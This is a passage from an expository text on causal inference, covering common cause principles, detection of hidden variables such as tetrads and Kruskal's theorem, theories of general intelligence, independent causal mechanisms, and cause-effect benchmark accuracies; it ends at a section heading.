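A proposal from John-Mark Allen, Jonathan Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum Common Causes and Quantum Causal Models*, is to keep Reichenbach's postulate and replace his criterion. The common cause is the entangled pair itself, a quantum system. In place of a sum over values of $\lambda$, the joint probability is

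$$P(A, B \mid a, b) = \mathrm{Tr}\left[\rho\,(M_{A \mid a} \otimes N_{B \mid b})\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the quantum state of the pair and the operators $M$ and $N$ represent the two measurements. The measurements still factorize, since each involves only its own particle and its own direction. But no classical variable exists whose value would make the results independent. When the common cause behaves classically, the new criterion reduces to the old one. This fits the experiments without influences at a distance, but Reichenbach thought that a common cause explains a coincidence partly because the events are independent relative to it, and that part of the explanation is gone.

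### Which failures matter for ordinary data

Researchers working with patient records or photographs can ignore most of these counterexamples. A classical common cause could reproduce any trace of entanglement in such data, and randomness like that in Cartwright's factory usually reflects an unrecorded step. In that case, the principle correctly implies that a variable is missing.

Trends are a much more common danger, because the correlations they produce don't fade as the dataset grows. Two unrelated quantities that drift through a long video, such as the daylight and the position of a moored boat, can be as strongly correlated as if one cause moved both. Looking at changes instead of levels often helps. For random walks, Xie and Zhu also derive a correct test, whose threshold stays fixed as the record grows. Selection is harder to detect from the data alone. If people mostly upload photographs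 that contain either a striking animal or a striking landscape, the two will be negatively correlated in the collection, and you can only tell why if you know how the pictures got there.

People can easily avoid logically related variables when they choose the variables themselves. In representation learning, the network learns the variables, and an ordinary training objective doesn't prevent it from computing $A + B$ and $A - B$, where $A$ and $B$ are the real causes. These coordinates would then be dependent even with every common cause of $A$ and $B$ held fixed, and there would be no further hidden cause to find.

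## Inferring a hidden common cause from observed correlations

The common cause principle implies that a correlation has a cause, but it doesn't specify what the cause is, how often it occurs or how strongly it acts. In Reichenbach's story of the travelling actors, we knew about the tainted food. Someone with only a nightly record of who was ill would have to infer the cause from that record, and a record of two actors is consistent with a great many possible causes.

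### Why one correlation reveals so little

It is easy to construct a variable that screens off a correlation. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved that some variable $\lambda$ makes a set of two-valued variables conditionally independent if and only if the set has a joint distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of values. Variables that someone has recorded together always have one. (Bell's experiment is different, because nobody can measure the same particle along two directions at once.)

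In the proof, $\lambda$ has a separate value for each combination of outcomes. For the two actors it has four values: both ill, only the man ill, only the woman ill, and neither ill. Each value determines both illnesses, so they are trivially independent given $\lambda$. This $\lambda$ only relabels the observed outcomes, and Suppes and Zanotti admit that its artificial character "severely limits its scientific interest". *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time* (Suppes, 1988) restates the theorem for variables with more than two values.

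Insisting on a single event $C$ that meets Reichenbach's four conditions doesn't help much. Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó (2008), in *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause*, show that two of its probabilities, $t = p(A \mid C)$ and $s = p(B \mid C)$, remain free within limits. The choice of $t$ and $s$ then determines everything else, including how often the cause occurs:

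$$p(C) = \frac{p(A \cap B) - p(A)\,p(B)}{[p(A) - t]\,[p(B) - s] + p(A \cap B) - p(A)\,p(B)}$$

The lower limits are $t \geq p(A \mid B)$ and $s \geq p(B \mid A)$. For the actors, who are each ill on 17% of nights and both ill on 7.3%, any values between 0.43 and 1 will do. Here are three of the possible causes:

| How often the cause occurs | Each actor's chance of illness if it occurs | Each actor's chance of illness otherwise |
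|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 100% | 11.7% |
| 10.0% | 80% | 10.0% |
| 28.8% | 50% | 3.6% |

The middle row is the tainted food, but the record of the two actors fits all three rows exactly.

The method Hofer-Szabó and his coauthors use to add such an event to a probability model shows that the event need not be a cause. It is like having a clerk go through the finished record and randomly mark 98.7% of the nights when both actors were ill, 74.3% of those when only one was, and 9.8% of the rest. These marks meet all four conditions, with the probabilities in the bottom row, although they caused nobody's illness.

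The correlation also doesn't determine how many values the hidden common cause has. In *Do Reichenbachian Common Cause Systems of Arbitrary Finite Size Exist?*, Mazzola and Evans (2017) found a gap in an earlier proof that any such correlation can have a screening-off cause with any finite number of values, and offered an improved proof.

A single event can't always account for two correlations, as Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó proved in *Common-causes are not common common-causes*. For example, suppose two lamps on one circuit always go on and off together, as do two lamps on another, independent circuit. An event that screens off a perfect correlation has to determine the outcome, so it would have to match the state of both circuits, which is impossible when one is on and the other is off. But a cause with four values, one for each combination of the circuits' switch positions, works for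 both pairs. Hofer-Szabó points out more generally, in *EPR correlations, Bell inequalities and common cause systems*, that requiring a shared cause adds nothing unless one restricts the number of its values or how it acts.

### The tetrad test

A simple restriction is that every measurement depends on one hidden variable $H$ along a straight line, plus noise of its own:

$$X_i = \lambda_i H + \varepsilon_i, \qquad i = 1, \ldots, 4$$

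The noise terms are independent of one another and of $H$. If we scale every variable to have variance 1, the loading $\lambda_i$ is the correlation between $X_i$ and $H$, and the correlation between two measurements is the product of their loadings, $r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$.

Suppose that four school tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Multiplying the correlations in pairs, so that each product uses every test once, gives

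$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = 0.72 \times 0.42 = 0.3024$$

$$r_{13}\,r_{24} = 0.63 \times 0.48 = 0.3024$$

$$r_{14}\,r_{23} = 0.54 \times 0.56 = 0.3024$$

The products agree because each contains all four loadings once. Their differences are called tetrads, and the psychologist Charles Spearman used them to check whether a single general ability lay behind a set of test scores. *A Gaggle of Gs* (Tredoux, 2025) describes how he calculated them throughout a table of correlations and looked for values close to zero. Tests of conditional independence would find no independence here. For instance, holding the third score fixed only lowers the correlation between the first two from 0.72 to 0.57. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) uses the tetrad to illustrate how covariances can reveal a hidden variable that independences do not.

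Three tests are enough to calculate the loadings. For the first test, $\lambda_1^2 = r_{12}\,r_{13}/r_{23} = 0.72 \times 0.63/0.56 = 0.81$. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, used similar equations to deduce a single true correlation from several observed ones. But with three correlations and three unknown loadings, almost the only check is that no loading exceeds 1. Four tests give six correlations and four unknown loadings, which leaves two equations that the data could violate.

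A violation larger than sampling error would mean that this model is wrong, but would not necessarily show what is wrong with it. Suppose that tests 1 and 2 measure one ability, tests 3 and 4 measure another, and the correlation between the abilities is 0.8. Then $r_{12}\,r_{34}$ is still 0.3024, while the other two products fall to 0.1935. One product would also be larger than the other two if there were only one ability but pupils learned from test 1 how to do test 2. Curved relationships can also break the equalities, even when $H$ is the only common cause. For example, the tetrads need not vanish if two scores rise steadily with $H$ and the other two are highest at moderate values of $H$.

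### Three measurements of a discrete cause

When the hidden cause is discrete, such as whether food is tainted, three measurements that are independent given the cause can often identify it without assuming linear relationships.

Two measurements with two values each are too few to determine a model with a two-valued hidden cause. The model's unknowns are the probability of the cause and two conditional probabilities per measurement, five in total. The two-by-two table of measurements has only three free numbers, so two unknowns remain undetermined, as in Hofer-Szabó's formula. With a third measurement, the model has seven unknowns and the table has seven free numbers.

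Suppose a third actor shares the meals and reacts to them exactly as the other two do. If the top row of the table above is right, all three should be ill together on 6.2% of nights, compared with 5.2% for the middle row and 3.6% for the bottom row. A long enough record would then show which row is right. If two of the actors also infected each other, these percentages would be wrong, because their illnesses would no longer be independent given the food.

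A model's unknowns may not have a unique solution even when the table of observed probabilities has at least as many free numbers as the model has unknowns. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) cites a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no measurements. The model has 14 unknowns and the table has 15 free numbers, yet infinitely many settings of the unknowns give the same table.

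A theorem by Joseph Kruskal gives a sufficient condition for uniqueness. For each measurement, write out its distribution in each of the $r$ hidden classes as a row of numbers. Let $I$ be the largest number such that every choice of $I$ rows is linearly independent. The three-way table determines the model if

$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \geq 2r + 2$$

For the actors, $r = 2$ and each $I$ is 2, so both sides equal 6. A two-way table has no such guarantee because it is a matrix, and a matrix can usually be written as a product of two others in many ways, much as 12 is both $3 \times 4$ and $2 \times 6$.

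Allman and her coauthors extend this to larger models by dividing the measurements into three groups and treating each group as one measurement with many values. For eight hidden classes, seven yes-or-no measurements are enough. Two groups have three measurements each, which gives eight possible combinations per group, and the third group has the one remaining measurement, with two possible values. The total is $8 + 8 + 2 = 18$, the minimum the condition requires.

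Their results hold "generically", meaning for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. An exception would be a third actor whose illness has nothing to do with the food. One also has to know the number of classes beforehand. The calculation finds two unlabeled kinds of night, and a person has to work out that one of them is the kind with bad food.

### Unmeasured confounders and hidden hierarchies

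Real systems usually have several hidden variables. Ni distinguishes between finding the causal relations among the measured variables despite the hidden ones and reconstructing the hidden variables themselves. Reconstruction requires stronger assumptions.

The standard method for the more modest aim is FCI (Fast Causal Inference). It joins every pair of measured variables with a line, then removes the line if it finds that the pair is independent given some set of other variables, possibly empty. It also marks each end of the remaining lines. An arrowhead means that the variable at that end doesn't cause the other, a tail means that it does, and a circle means that this is undetermined.

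Suppose we don't know country sizes, but we know which countries ban stork hunting and which pay child benefits. Governments adopt these policies independently of each other and of country size. Countries with bans have more storks but not more births, and countries with benefits have more births but not more storks. If storks caused births, bans would be correlated with births, barring an exact cancellation, which the faithfulness assumption rules out. If births caused storks, benefits would be correlated with storks. So neither causes the other, and FCI puts an arrowhead at both ends of the line between them, which indicates a hidden common cause. The output doesn't identify that cause as country size. *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (2026) notes that FCI and its variants don't, in general, identify hidden variables or the relations among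 them.

Confounding can also leave the observed independences unchanged. In an example from Ni, $X$ affects $Y$, $Y$ affects $W$, and a hidden $H$ affects both $X$ and $Y$. $X$ and $W$ are still independent given $Y$, as they would be without $H$, but the regression of $Y$ on $X$ no longer measures the causal effect. If $H$ and the noise in $X$ each have variance 1, and a unit of $H$ adds one unit to both $X$ and $Y$, the regression slope is too high by 0.5. With normally distributed variables, no amount of data on $X$, $Y$ and $W$ would reveal the error.

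Reconstructing hidden variables relies on generalizations of the tetrad test. The correlations of tests 1 and 2 with tests 3 and 4 form a block:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.63 & 0.54 \\ 0.56 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row is 1.125 times the bottom row, so the block has rank 1. In a linear model, if $k$ hidden variables account for all the dependence between two groups of measurements, the block of covariances between the groups has rank at most $k$. The rank is therefore the smallest number of hidden variables that can connect the groups.

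Biwei Huang and colleagues used such rank conditions in 2022 to recover hierarchies of hidden variables. Roughly, the method groups measurements that share a hidden parent, then treats the parents as new variables and looks for their parents. For example, arithmetic and algebra scores might reveal a mathematical ability, and reading scores a verbal one. These two abilities might share a more general parent that no test measures directly.

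*Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) sets out the conditions on the graph. Every hidden variable must belong to a group with enough children and neighbours of its own for the variable to be detected from the ranks, and no three variables may all be directly connected to one another (a "triangle"). The ban on triangles matters because three correlated abilities could have a common parent or could affect one another directly, and in a linear model with normal noise either structure can produce the same correlations. The ban rules out the second structure, which leaves the common parent as the explanation.

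Linear models with several factors have another ambiguity. If $A$ and $B$ are independent factors with variance 1, replacing them with $(A + B)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(A - B)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves every covariance among the measurements unchanged, provided the loadings change to match. Ni points out that such a rotation can change which loadings are zero, and therefore which measurements appear to depend on which factor. Researchers need a further assumption to rule out these rotations, such as that certain measurements depend on only one factor.

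### Several discrete causes at once

Two-valued hidden variables can't be rotated in this way, because $A + B$ would have three values. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) uses this fact to recover several hidden variables and the causal graph among them from passive observations in a single environment.

Their model has $K$ two-valued hidden variables. Each measurement depends on some of these and is independent of the other measurements given all of them. The main theorem requires the following:

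- There are two separate sets of $K$ measurements in which each hidden variable has a measurement assigned to it, though that measurement may depend on other hidden variables too. The remaining measurements must between them respond to every hidden variable. This takes at least $2K + 1$ measurements.
- The measurements that one hidden variable affects never include all those that another affects.
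- Every combination of hidden values has a positive probability, and the hidden distribution is faithful to its graph.
- The quantity that drives each measurement is higher when all its hidden causes are present than when any is absent.

The researcher must also know $K$ and the type of distribution that each measurement follows. Generically, the data then determine the joint distribution of the hidden variables and which measurements each one affects, up to the numbering of the hidden variables. They determine the hidden graph only up to Markov equivalence, so the direction of some arrows may remain unknown.

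The proof begins with Kruskal's theorem, which recovers the combined hidden states but not how they divide into variables. With $K = 2$ there are four states, and 24 ways to assign them to the four combinations of two yes-or-no variables. The condition on overlapping measurements leaves eight of these assignments, which differ only in the order of the variables and in which value counts as "yes". The condition that causes raise their measurements fixes the "yes" values, leaving only the two orders. Zhang and colleagues construct a case with four hidden variables and 12 measurements that violates the overlap condition, and in which a set of parameter values with positive measure is not identifiable.

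In simulations with five hidden variables and 10,000 continuous observations, the new method made no errors in 100 runs on each of three graphs. A 2021 method by Bohdan Kivva and colleagues made about 22 errors per graph, though it doesn't assume that the number of hidden variables or the type of distribution is known. In a harder case with 13 hidden variables and 81 arrows, the new method averaged 1.0 error from 7,000 continuous observations but 14.1 from yes-or-no data.

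They also generated 10,000 images of a seesaw. Each of two balls may or may not sit on a tray at one end. A third ball, at the other end, rises with probability 0.8 if both are present and 0.2 otherwise. When it rises, it usually reveals a fourth ball behind it. The method recovered the correct graph from images reduced to $16 \times 16$ black or white blocks. This is encouraging for a method working from pixels, although the researchers supplied the number of hidden variables and most blocks responded to no more than one of them. The theorem also doesn't cover this setup, because the fourth ball is never visible when the third is down, so some combinations have zero probability.

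The real data are the times that 620 American eighth-graders spent on 29 screens of the 2019 TIMSS mathematics test. The test's designers had already specified which of seven skills each item assesses, so the method only had to find the relations among the skills. It placed "Knowing", "Applying" and "Reasoning" on one path and linked "Number" to "Algebra" and to "Data and Probability". Zhang and colleagues find this plausible, but nobody knows the true graph. The sample also has fewer than five students on average for each of the 128 possible combinations of seven two-valued skills.

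### The general factor of intelligence

All of these methods assume that a few hidden variables produce the correlations. The longest-running dispute about that assumption concerns intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Spearman explained this by a general factor, $g$, that contributes to every test. If the tetrads vanish, the data fit his explanation. The main objection is that the same data also fit explanations without a general factor.

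Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, recall that Godfrey Thomson realized this as early as 1914. In Thomson's model, the mind contains a large number $N$ of small independent elements, called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If test $i$ uses a fraction $p_i$ of the bonds, tests $i$ and $j$ share about $p_i p_j N$, so their expected correlation is

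$$r_{ij} = \frac{p_i\,p_j\,N}{\sqrt{p_i N}\,\sqrt{p_j N}} = \sqrt{p_i\,p_j}$$

Fractions of 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36 give exactly the correlations of the four school tests above. Only about 9% of the bonds would contribute to all four tests, and that share would shrink with every test added.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another alternative, mutualism, in 2006. In this model, abilities help one another to grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books. A simple version of where this growth ends up is

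$$x_i = a_i + m \sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's final level of ability $i$, $a_i$ is the level it would reach alone, and $m$ is the strength of the help it gets from each of the other abilities. Suppose there are four abilities, the $a_i$ are independent with equal variance, and $m = 0.2$. Solving the equations gives a correlation of 2/3 between every pair of abilities. All the tetrads vanish, as they would if each ability had a loading of 0.82 on a general factor. If the abilities help one another unequally, the tetrads need not vanish exactly, but the correlations are still positive.

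Tredoux argues that Thomson's model is no real alternative to Spearman's, because any bond can contribute to any test. On this view, the bonds are general ability divided into pieces, and the fraction of bonds that a test uses corresponds to its loading. *Measuring mental capacity* agrees that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, but says they give radically different accounts of how the brain works. Tredoux is right that chance alone doesn't produce the pattern of correlations, because the model assumes bonds that are useful for every kind of test. But the models differ in more than wording, because a single quantity and thousands of independent ones offer different targets for anyone who wants to change a score.

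A method that rules out direct effects among the measured abilities would infer a nonexistent hidden cause from correlations like those in the mutualism example. FCI avoids this mistake. It would find no independences under any of the three explanations, so it would leave a circle at both ends of every line, meaning that the cause of the correlations is undetermined.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

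The timing of changes offers some evidence. If abilities help one another grow, children whose vocabulary improves should later improve in other abilities, and the correlations between abilities should strengthen as the children develop. But a common cause that affects vocabulary before other abilities could produce a similar sequence.

A notebook on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* suggests a geometric way to distinguish factor models from Thomson's. A factor model with fewer factors than tests confines people's expected scores to a line, a plane or some other restricted set, whereas Thomson's model doesn't if there are more abilities than tests. Repeated testing would help average out noise, but lasting skills specific to one test would also move people off the line, even if Spearman's single-factor model were right.

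Interventions are more informative because the models predict different results. Suppose a course raises the first ability by one unit and directly affects nothing else. In Spearman's model, the other abilities don't change, because each ability is an effect of $g$ and not a cause of the others. In the mutualism example, each of the other three rises by $d = 1/3$. This is the solution of $d = 0.2\,(1 + 2d)$, since each gains 0.2 times the increase in the first ability and in each of the other two. The first ability doesn't rise further, because a perfect intervention cuts it off from its causes.

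Thomson's model predicts that training will raise scores on any test that uses the trained bonds. If a course strengthens a large random selection of bonds, the four school scores should rise in proportions of about 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7 to 0.6, measured in standard deviations. Raising $g$ would have the same effect, so an intervention as broad as an extra year of school might not distinguish the models. Narrow training could distinguish them, because strengthening a few bonds should help an irregular set of tests, while raising $g$ should help all of them in fixed proportions.

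It is hard to find an intervention that is narrow enough. A vocabulary course may also improve pupils' concentration or their confidence in taking tests, and then every score could rise under any of the three models. Researchers would need separate evidence about what the course changed before they could use its results to choose between the models.

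## The principle of independent causal mechanisms

A course that changed only vocabulary would help to choose between theories of intelligence, but such a course is possible only if one part of the mind can change while the others stay the same. The principle of independent causal mechanisms is the assumption that causal systems generally have separable parts like this. Schölkopf and colleagues describe a system as consisting of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". In a probabilistic model, each module is a mechanism $P(X_i \mid PA_i)$, one factor of the causal factorization.

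That wording combines a claim about influence, that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, with a claim about information, that knowing one mechanism doesn't help us infer the others. Both seem right for altitude and temperature. Building weather stations on mountains doesn't change how air cools with height, and we can't infer how fast it cools from a list of the stations' altitudes.

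*Causality in the human niche* (2025) treats the two readings as separate principles, and one can hold when the other fails. For example, two radios from the same production line have the same circuits. Rewiring one has no effect on the other, so the influence reading holds. But someone who opens one also learns how the other works, so the information reading fails.

Neither reading implies that the variables are independent. A light switch and its lamp are almost perfectly correlated because of the wiring, which determines the mechanism $P(\text{lamp} \mid \text{switch})$. The habits of the person who uses the switch determine the other mechanism, $P(\text{switch})$, and have nothing to do with the wiring. In a connected causal graph, most variables are dependent even if every mechanism is independent of the others.

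### From economics to machine learning

The influence reading comes from economics. In the 1930s the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch called a relation "autonomous" to the extent that it survives changes in other relations. His former student Trygve Haavelmo explained the idea in 1944 with a car. A driver on a flat, dry road could work out very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the accelerator. That relation would fail if the road sloped or a mechanic altered the engine, but the physical laws behind it would still hold.

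Herbert Simon based a test of causal order on autonomy. Schölkopf and colleagues, citing the economist Kevin Hoover, report Simon's invariance criterion as saying that the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention. Judea Pearl later made autonomy central to his account of causal models. He suggested looking for causes in long-running studies whose conditions vary slightly, because the variation would remove accidental independences but leave structural ones.

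The information reading is more recent. Jan Lemeire and Erik Dirkx proposed a version of it in 2006, and Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf developed the theory. In 2017, Janzing, Schölkopf and Jonas Peters presented both readings as one principle in the textbook *Elements of Causal Inference*. The information reading is attractive because it could let researchers infer the direction of causation from a single dataset, without intervening. Doing so requires a precise definition of "information".

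### Algorithmic independence

Shannon's measure of information describes how much we can learn about one random variable from another, so it doesn't apply directly to mechanisms, which are normally fixed. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008; journal version 2010) uses Kolmogorov complexity instead. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(s)$ of a string of bits $s$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits.

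Two strings are algorithmically independent if compressing them together saves nothing compared with compressing them separately. For the mechanisms of a causal model, this means

$$K(P(X_1, \ldots, X_n)) \stackrel{+}{=} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K(P(X_i \mid PA_i))$$

where the plus sign allows a difference that doesn't grow with the complexity of the distribution.

Janzing and Schölkopf illustrate the condition with a two-valued cause and an effect that follows one of two bell curves. Suppose a field contains equal numbers of dwarf and tall sunflowers. Heights in each variety are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma = 20$ cm, around averages of 100 cm and 200 cm. Three numbers describe how variety affects height: $\sigma$, the midpoint $\mu = 150$ cm between the two averages, and the distance $\lambda = 50$ cm from the midpoint to each average. None of them appears in the distribution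 of varieties, which is half and half.

In the other direction, the distribution of heights has two humps and needs all three numbers. The probability that a plant of height $y$ is of the tall variety is

$$P(\text{tall} \mid y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\frac{\lambda\,(y - \mu)}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

This is 50% at 150 cm and 88% at 158 cm. It contains $\mu$ again, as well as $\lambda/\sigma^2$, so anyone who already knows the distribution of heights needs almost no extra information to describe this function. If height caused variety, the switch from dwarf to tall would have to occur exactly midway between the humps, with a sharpness that matched their width. If the switch moved to 170 cm, the heights within each variety would no longer follow a bell curve. Janzing and Schölkopf would reject the hypothesis that height causes variety because of this match, without comparing it with the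 alternative.

A counting argument suggests that such matches are typical of the wrong direction. With $N$ possible distributions of the cause and $M$ possible mechanisms, there are $N \times M$ combinations. The distribution of the effect and the probability of the cause given the effect each usually depend on both choices, so each may take as many bits to describe as the cause's distribution and the mechanism together. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the backward description is at most about twice as long as the forward one, and construct cases that reach this limit.

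The condition also explains why the exact cancellations that violate faithfulness should be rare. They require the parameters of different mechanisms to match exactly, as when a direct effect of −2 cancels an indirect effect of 2. Lemeire and Dirkx showed that faithfulness follows from algorithmic independence.

The main problem is that no program can calculate $K$ for every string. A compression program gives only an upper limit. For example, an ordinary one can't shorten a long list of the digits of $\pi$ beyond coding each digit efficiently, although a short program can print the whole list. Algorithmic dependence is a difference between several such quantities, so an estimate based on upper limits can be too high or too low. Exact probabilities are also a problem, because a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number has infinite complexity, while one with a bias of $1/\pi$ counts as simple.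 Janzing and Schölkopf therefore suggest describing probabilities only to a limited accuracy.

Practical methods therefore replace $K$ with a computable substitute. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) discusses the most common one, minimum description length. A researcher chooses a class of models, uses it to measure how many bits are needed to describe the data in each causal direction, and infers the direction with the shorter description.

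The choice of substitute can change the result. In *One Ruler*, Stienstra (2026) sorted one variable by the other, took the differences between neighbouring values and measured how well the program bzip2 compressed them. He compared this method with SLOPE, a description-length method that fits regression curves. On artificial categorical data, the compression method was right about every pair in which several causes led to one definite effect and wrong about every pair in which one cause led at random to several effects, while SLOPE did the reverse.

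### The slope test

A simpler test applies when the effect is an invertible function of the cause, with no noise. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) compares where the cause's values are concentrated with where the function is steep, instead of measuring the complexity of whole mechanisms. If the cause's distribution and the function are unrelated, these two features should be uncorrelated.

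Let $X$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let $Y = X^2$. The inverse function is $g(y) = \sqrt{y}$, with slope $1/(2\sqrt{y})$. To find the density of $Y$, note that $Y$ is below $y$ exactly when $X$ is below $\sqrt{y}$, which has probability $\sqrt{y}$. Differentiating gives

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{y}} = g'(y)$$

The density of $Y$ equals the slope of the inverse function at every point. In the true causal direction, the density of $X$ is flat and contains no information about the function. If $Y$ caused $X$ instead, it would have to be a coincidence that the values of $Y$ were most concentrated exactly where the mechanism from $Y$ to $X$ was steepest.

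For causes that aren't uniform, Daniušis and colleagues assume that the density of $X$ and the logarithm of the slope have zero covariance over the interval:

$$\int_0^1 [\,p(x) - 1\,]\,\log f'(x)\,dx = 0$$

They prove that the corresponding covariance in the backward direction can't then be negative. In this example it is exactly 0.5. The assumption also gives a decision rule. Under it, the logarithm of the slope has the same average whether we weight the points by the density of $X$ or equally. The equally weighted average is never above zero for an increasing function from 0 to 1, because the average slope is 1 and the average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average. So if $X$ causes $Y$, the density-weighted average should be negative or zero too. Here it is $\log 2 - 1$, or about −0.31. Swapping $X$ and $Y$ gives +0.31, so we correctly infer that $X$ causes $Y$.

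With real data, the test sorts the points by $X$ and averages the logarithm of the slope between neighbouring points. The test is inconclusive when the function is a straight line, because both quantities are then zero. The result also depends on the scale used for each variable. Recording $\sqrt{Y}$ instead of $Y$ would turn the curve in this example into a straight line.

### The causal de Finetti theorem

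Both of these approaches look for a match between mechanisms in one distribution. A third approach treats mechanisms as varying from group to group, so their independence can be defined in ordinary statistical terms.

It builds on a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1931. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Balls drawn with replacement from an urn of unknown composition are exchangeable but not independent, because each black ball is evidence that the urn contains many black balls. De Finetti showed that any infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no observations behaves as if someone first drew a hidden parameter, such as the urn's composition, and then made each observation independently given that parameter.

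Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, extended the theorem to pairs. Let $(X_1, Y_1), (X_2, Y_2), \ldots$ be an infinite exchangeable sequence of pairs of yes-or-no variables, and suppose that for every $n$

$$(Y_1, \ldots, Y_n) \perp X_{n+1} \mid (X_1, \ldots, X_n)$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". Then the joint probability of the first $N$ pairs has the form

$$P(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_N, y_N) = \iint \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid x_n, \psi)\,p(x_n \mid \theta)\,d\mu(\theta)\,d\nu(\psi)$$

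One hidden parameter, $\theta$, controls the distribution of $X$, and another, $\psi$, controls how $Y$ responds to $X$. The parameters have separate measures, $\mu$ and $\nu$, so they are statistically independent, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about the other.

Their example is a hospital in which patients' symptoms cause the doctors' diagnoses. The condition means that, once we know a patient's symptoms, another patient's symptoms don't help us predict the first patient's diagnosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either 20% or 80% of a hospital's patients have a cough, and that its doctors diagnose flu in either 50% or 90% of coughing patients and never in patients without a cough. The four combinations are equally common. A coughing patient then has a 70% chance of a flu diagnosis whether or not the next patient coughs, because the next patient's symptoms are evidence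 about how common coughs are at the hospital, but not about how its doctors diagnose them.

The corresponding condition for the reverse direction fails. A patient without a flu diagnosis has a cough with probability 34% if another patient at the same hospital has a flu diagnosis, and 19% if the other patient doesn't. The other patient's diagnosis suggests that coughs are common at this hospital, and knowing the first patient's own diagnosis doesn't make that evidence irrelevant. Only one of the two conditions holds, which reveals the causal direction.

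The method needs data grouped by hospital. Within a single hospital, both parameters are fixed and the patients are independent, so both conditions hold trivially. Removing the hospital names from the records leaves one joint distribution of symptoms and diagnoses, which fits either causal direction. The method also requires both parameters to vary between hospitals.

In simulations by Guo and colleagues with two observations per group, accuracy rose to 100% as the number of groups increased from 100 to 4,000. For graphs with three and four variables, they used 10,000 and 100,000 groups. The theorem covers variables with finitely many values. The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that $\theta$ and $\psi$ are independent. If doctors in areas with a lot of flu learn to diagnose it more readily, the test could fail even though symptoms still cause diagnoses.

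### Tests on cause-effect pairs

If causes and mechanisms are independent in the information sense, we should be able to tell cause from effect in real data more often than by chance. The usual test is the Tübingen pairs, a collection of datasets that each contain two variables whose causal direction is known, such as a person's age and height. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, tested 37 versions of several methods on 100 such pairs. Many pairs came from the same source, so they weighted the 100 pairs to count as only 37.

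Their most consistent method assumes additive noise: $Y = f(X) + U$, with $U$ independent of $X$. Apart from exceptions such as a straight line with normal noise, a distribution can fit this form in only one direction. The method was right in 63 ± 10% of cases. The slope test did better than chance, but fell to chance level when the researchers added a little noise to the data. They couldn't fully explain its results, and one of its best variants only compared how spread out each variable was relative to its range. They concluded that the benchmark was too small for any method's result to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods. With that correction, an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 independent pairs to be significant.

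Later studies report higher scores, but they don't always calculate them the same way. SLOPE's published accuracy is 82.4%. Stienstra found that this figure excludes the pairs for which the method gave no answer, and that SLOPE's original program scores 77.2% when it must answer for every pair. *FoundCause* (2026) introduces a neural network for causal discovery and compares it with earlier methods, including RECI, which infers the direction with the smaller prediction error, and SLOPPY, another regression method.

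| Method | Tested by | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | Mooij and colleagues | 63% ± 10 |
| Slope test, uniform reference | Stienstra | 66.1% |
| Slope test, normal reference | Stienstra | 54.5% |
| RECI | Stienstra | 70.7% |
| RECI | *FoundCause* | 63.7% |
| Compression of sorted data | Stienstra | 74.7% (95% interval 63.2 to 84.7) |
| SLOPE | Stienstra | 77.2% |
| SLOPPY | *FoundCause* | 69.8% |
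| FoundCause | *FoundCause* | 68.4% |

The two results for RECI differ by seven points, which is more than the gap between many of the methods. The weights also affect the scores. Without them, FoundCause is right on 78 of 102 pairs (76.5%), and SLOPPY falls to 60.3%. A likelihood-ratio test in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) scored 54.1% or 66.3% on 98 of the pairs, depending on the version.

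Guessing on 37 independent pairs would give 50% accuracy, with a standard error of about 8 points. The better methods are clearly above that, so the pairs do contain some asymmetry between cause and effect, but it is less clear that independent mechanisms are the reason. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) notes that the causes in this collection are more often discrete than the effects, which a method could exploit without detecting anything about mechanisms. Stienstra's compression method also failed a test he had registered in advance. It should have favored neither direction for reversible functions without noise, but its average accuracy was 27.6% because the way it rounds the data interacts with the shape of the curve.

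In *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) generated artificial pairs from a model based on the causal de Finetti theorem and trained a neural network only on these pairs. The network performed competitively on the Tübingen pairs, and the artificial data resembled the real data more closely than other synthetic datasets did. This is better evidence for the principle than another high score, though the resemblance might come from other features of their model.

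### When unlabelled data help

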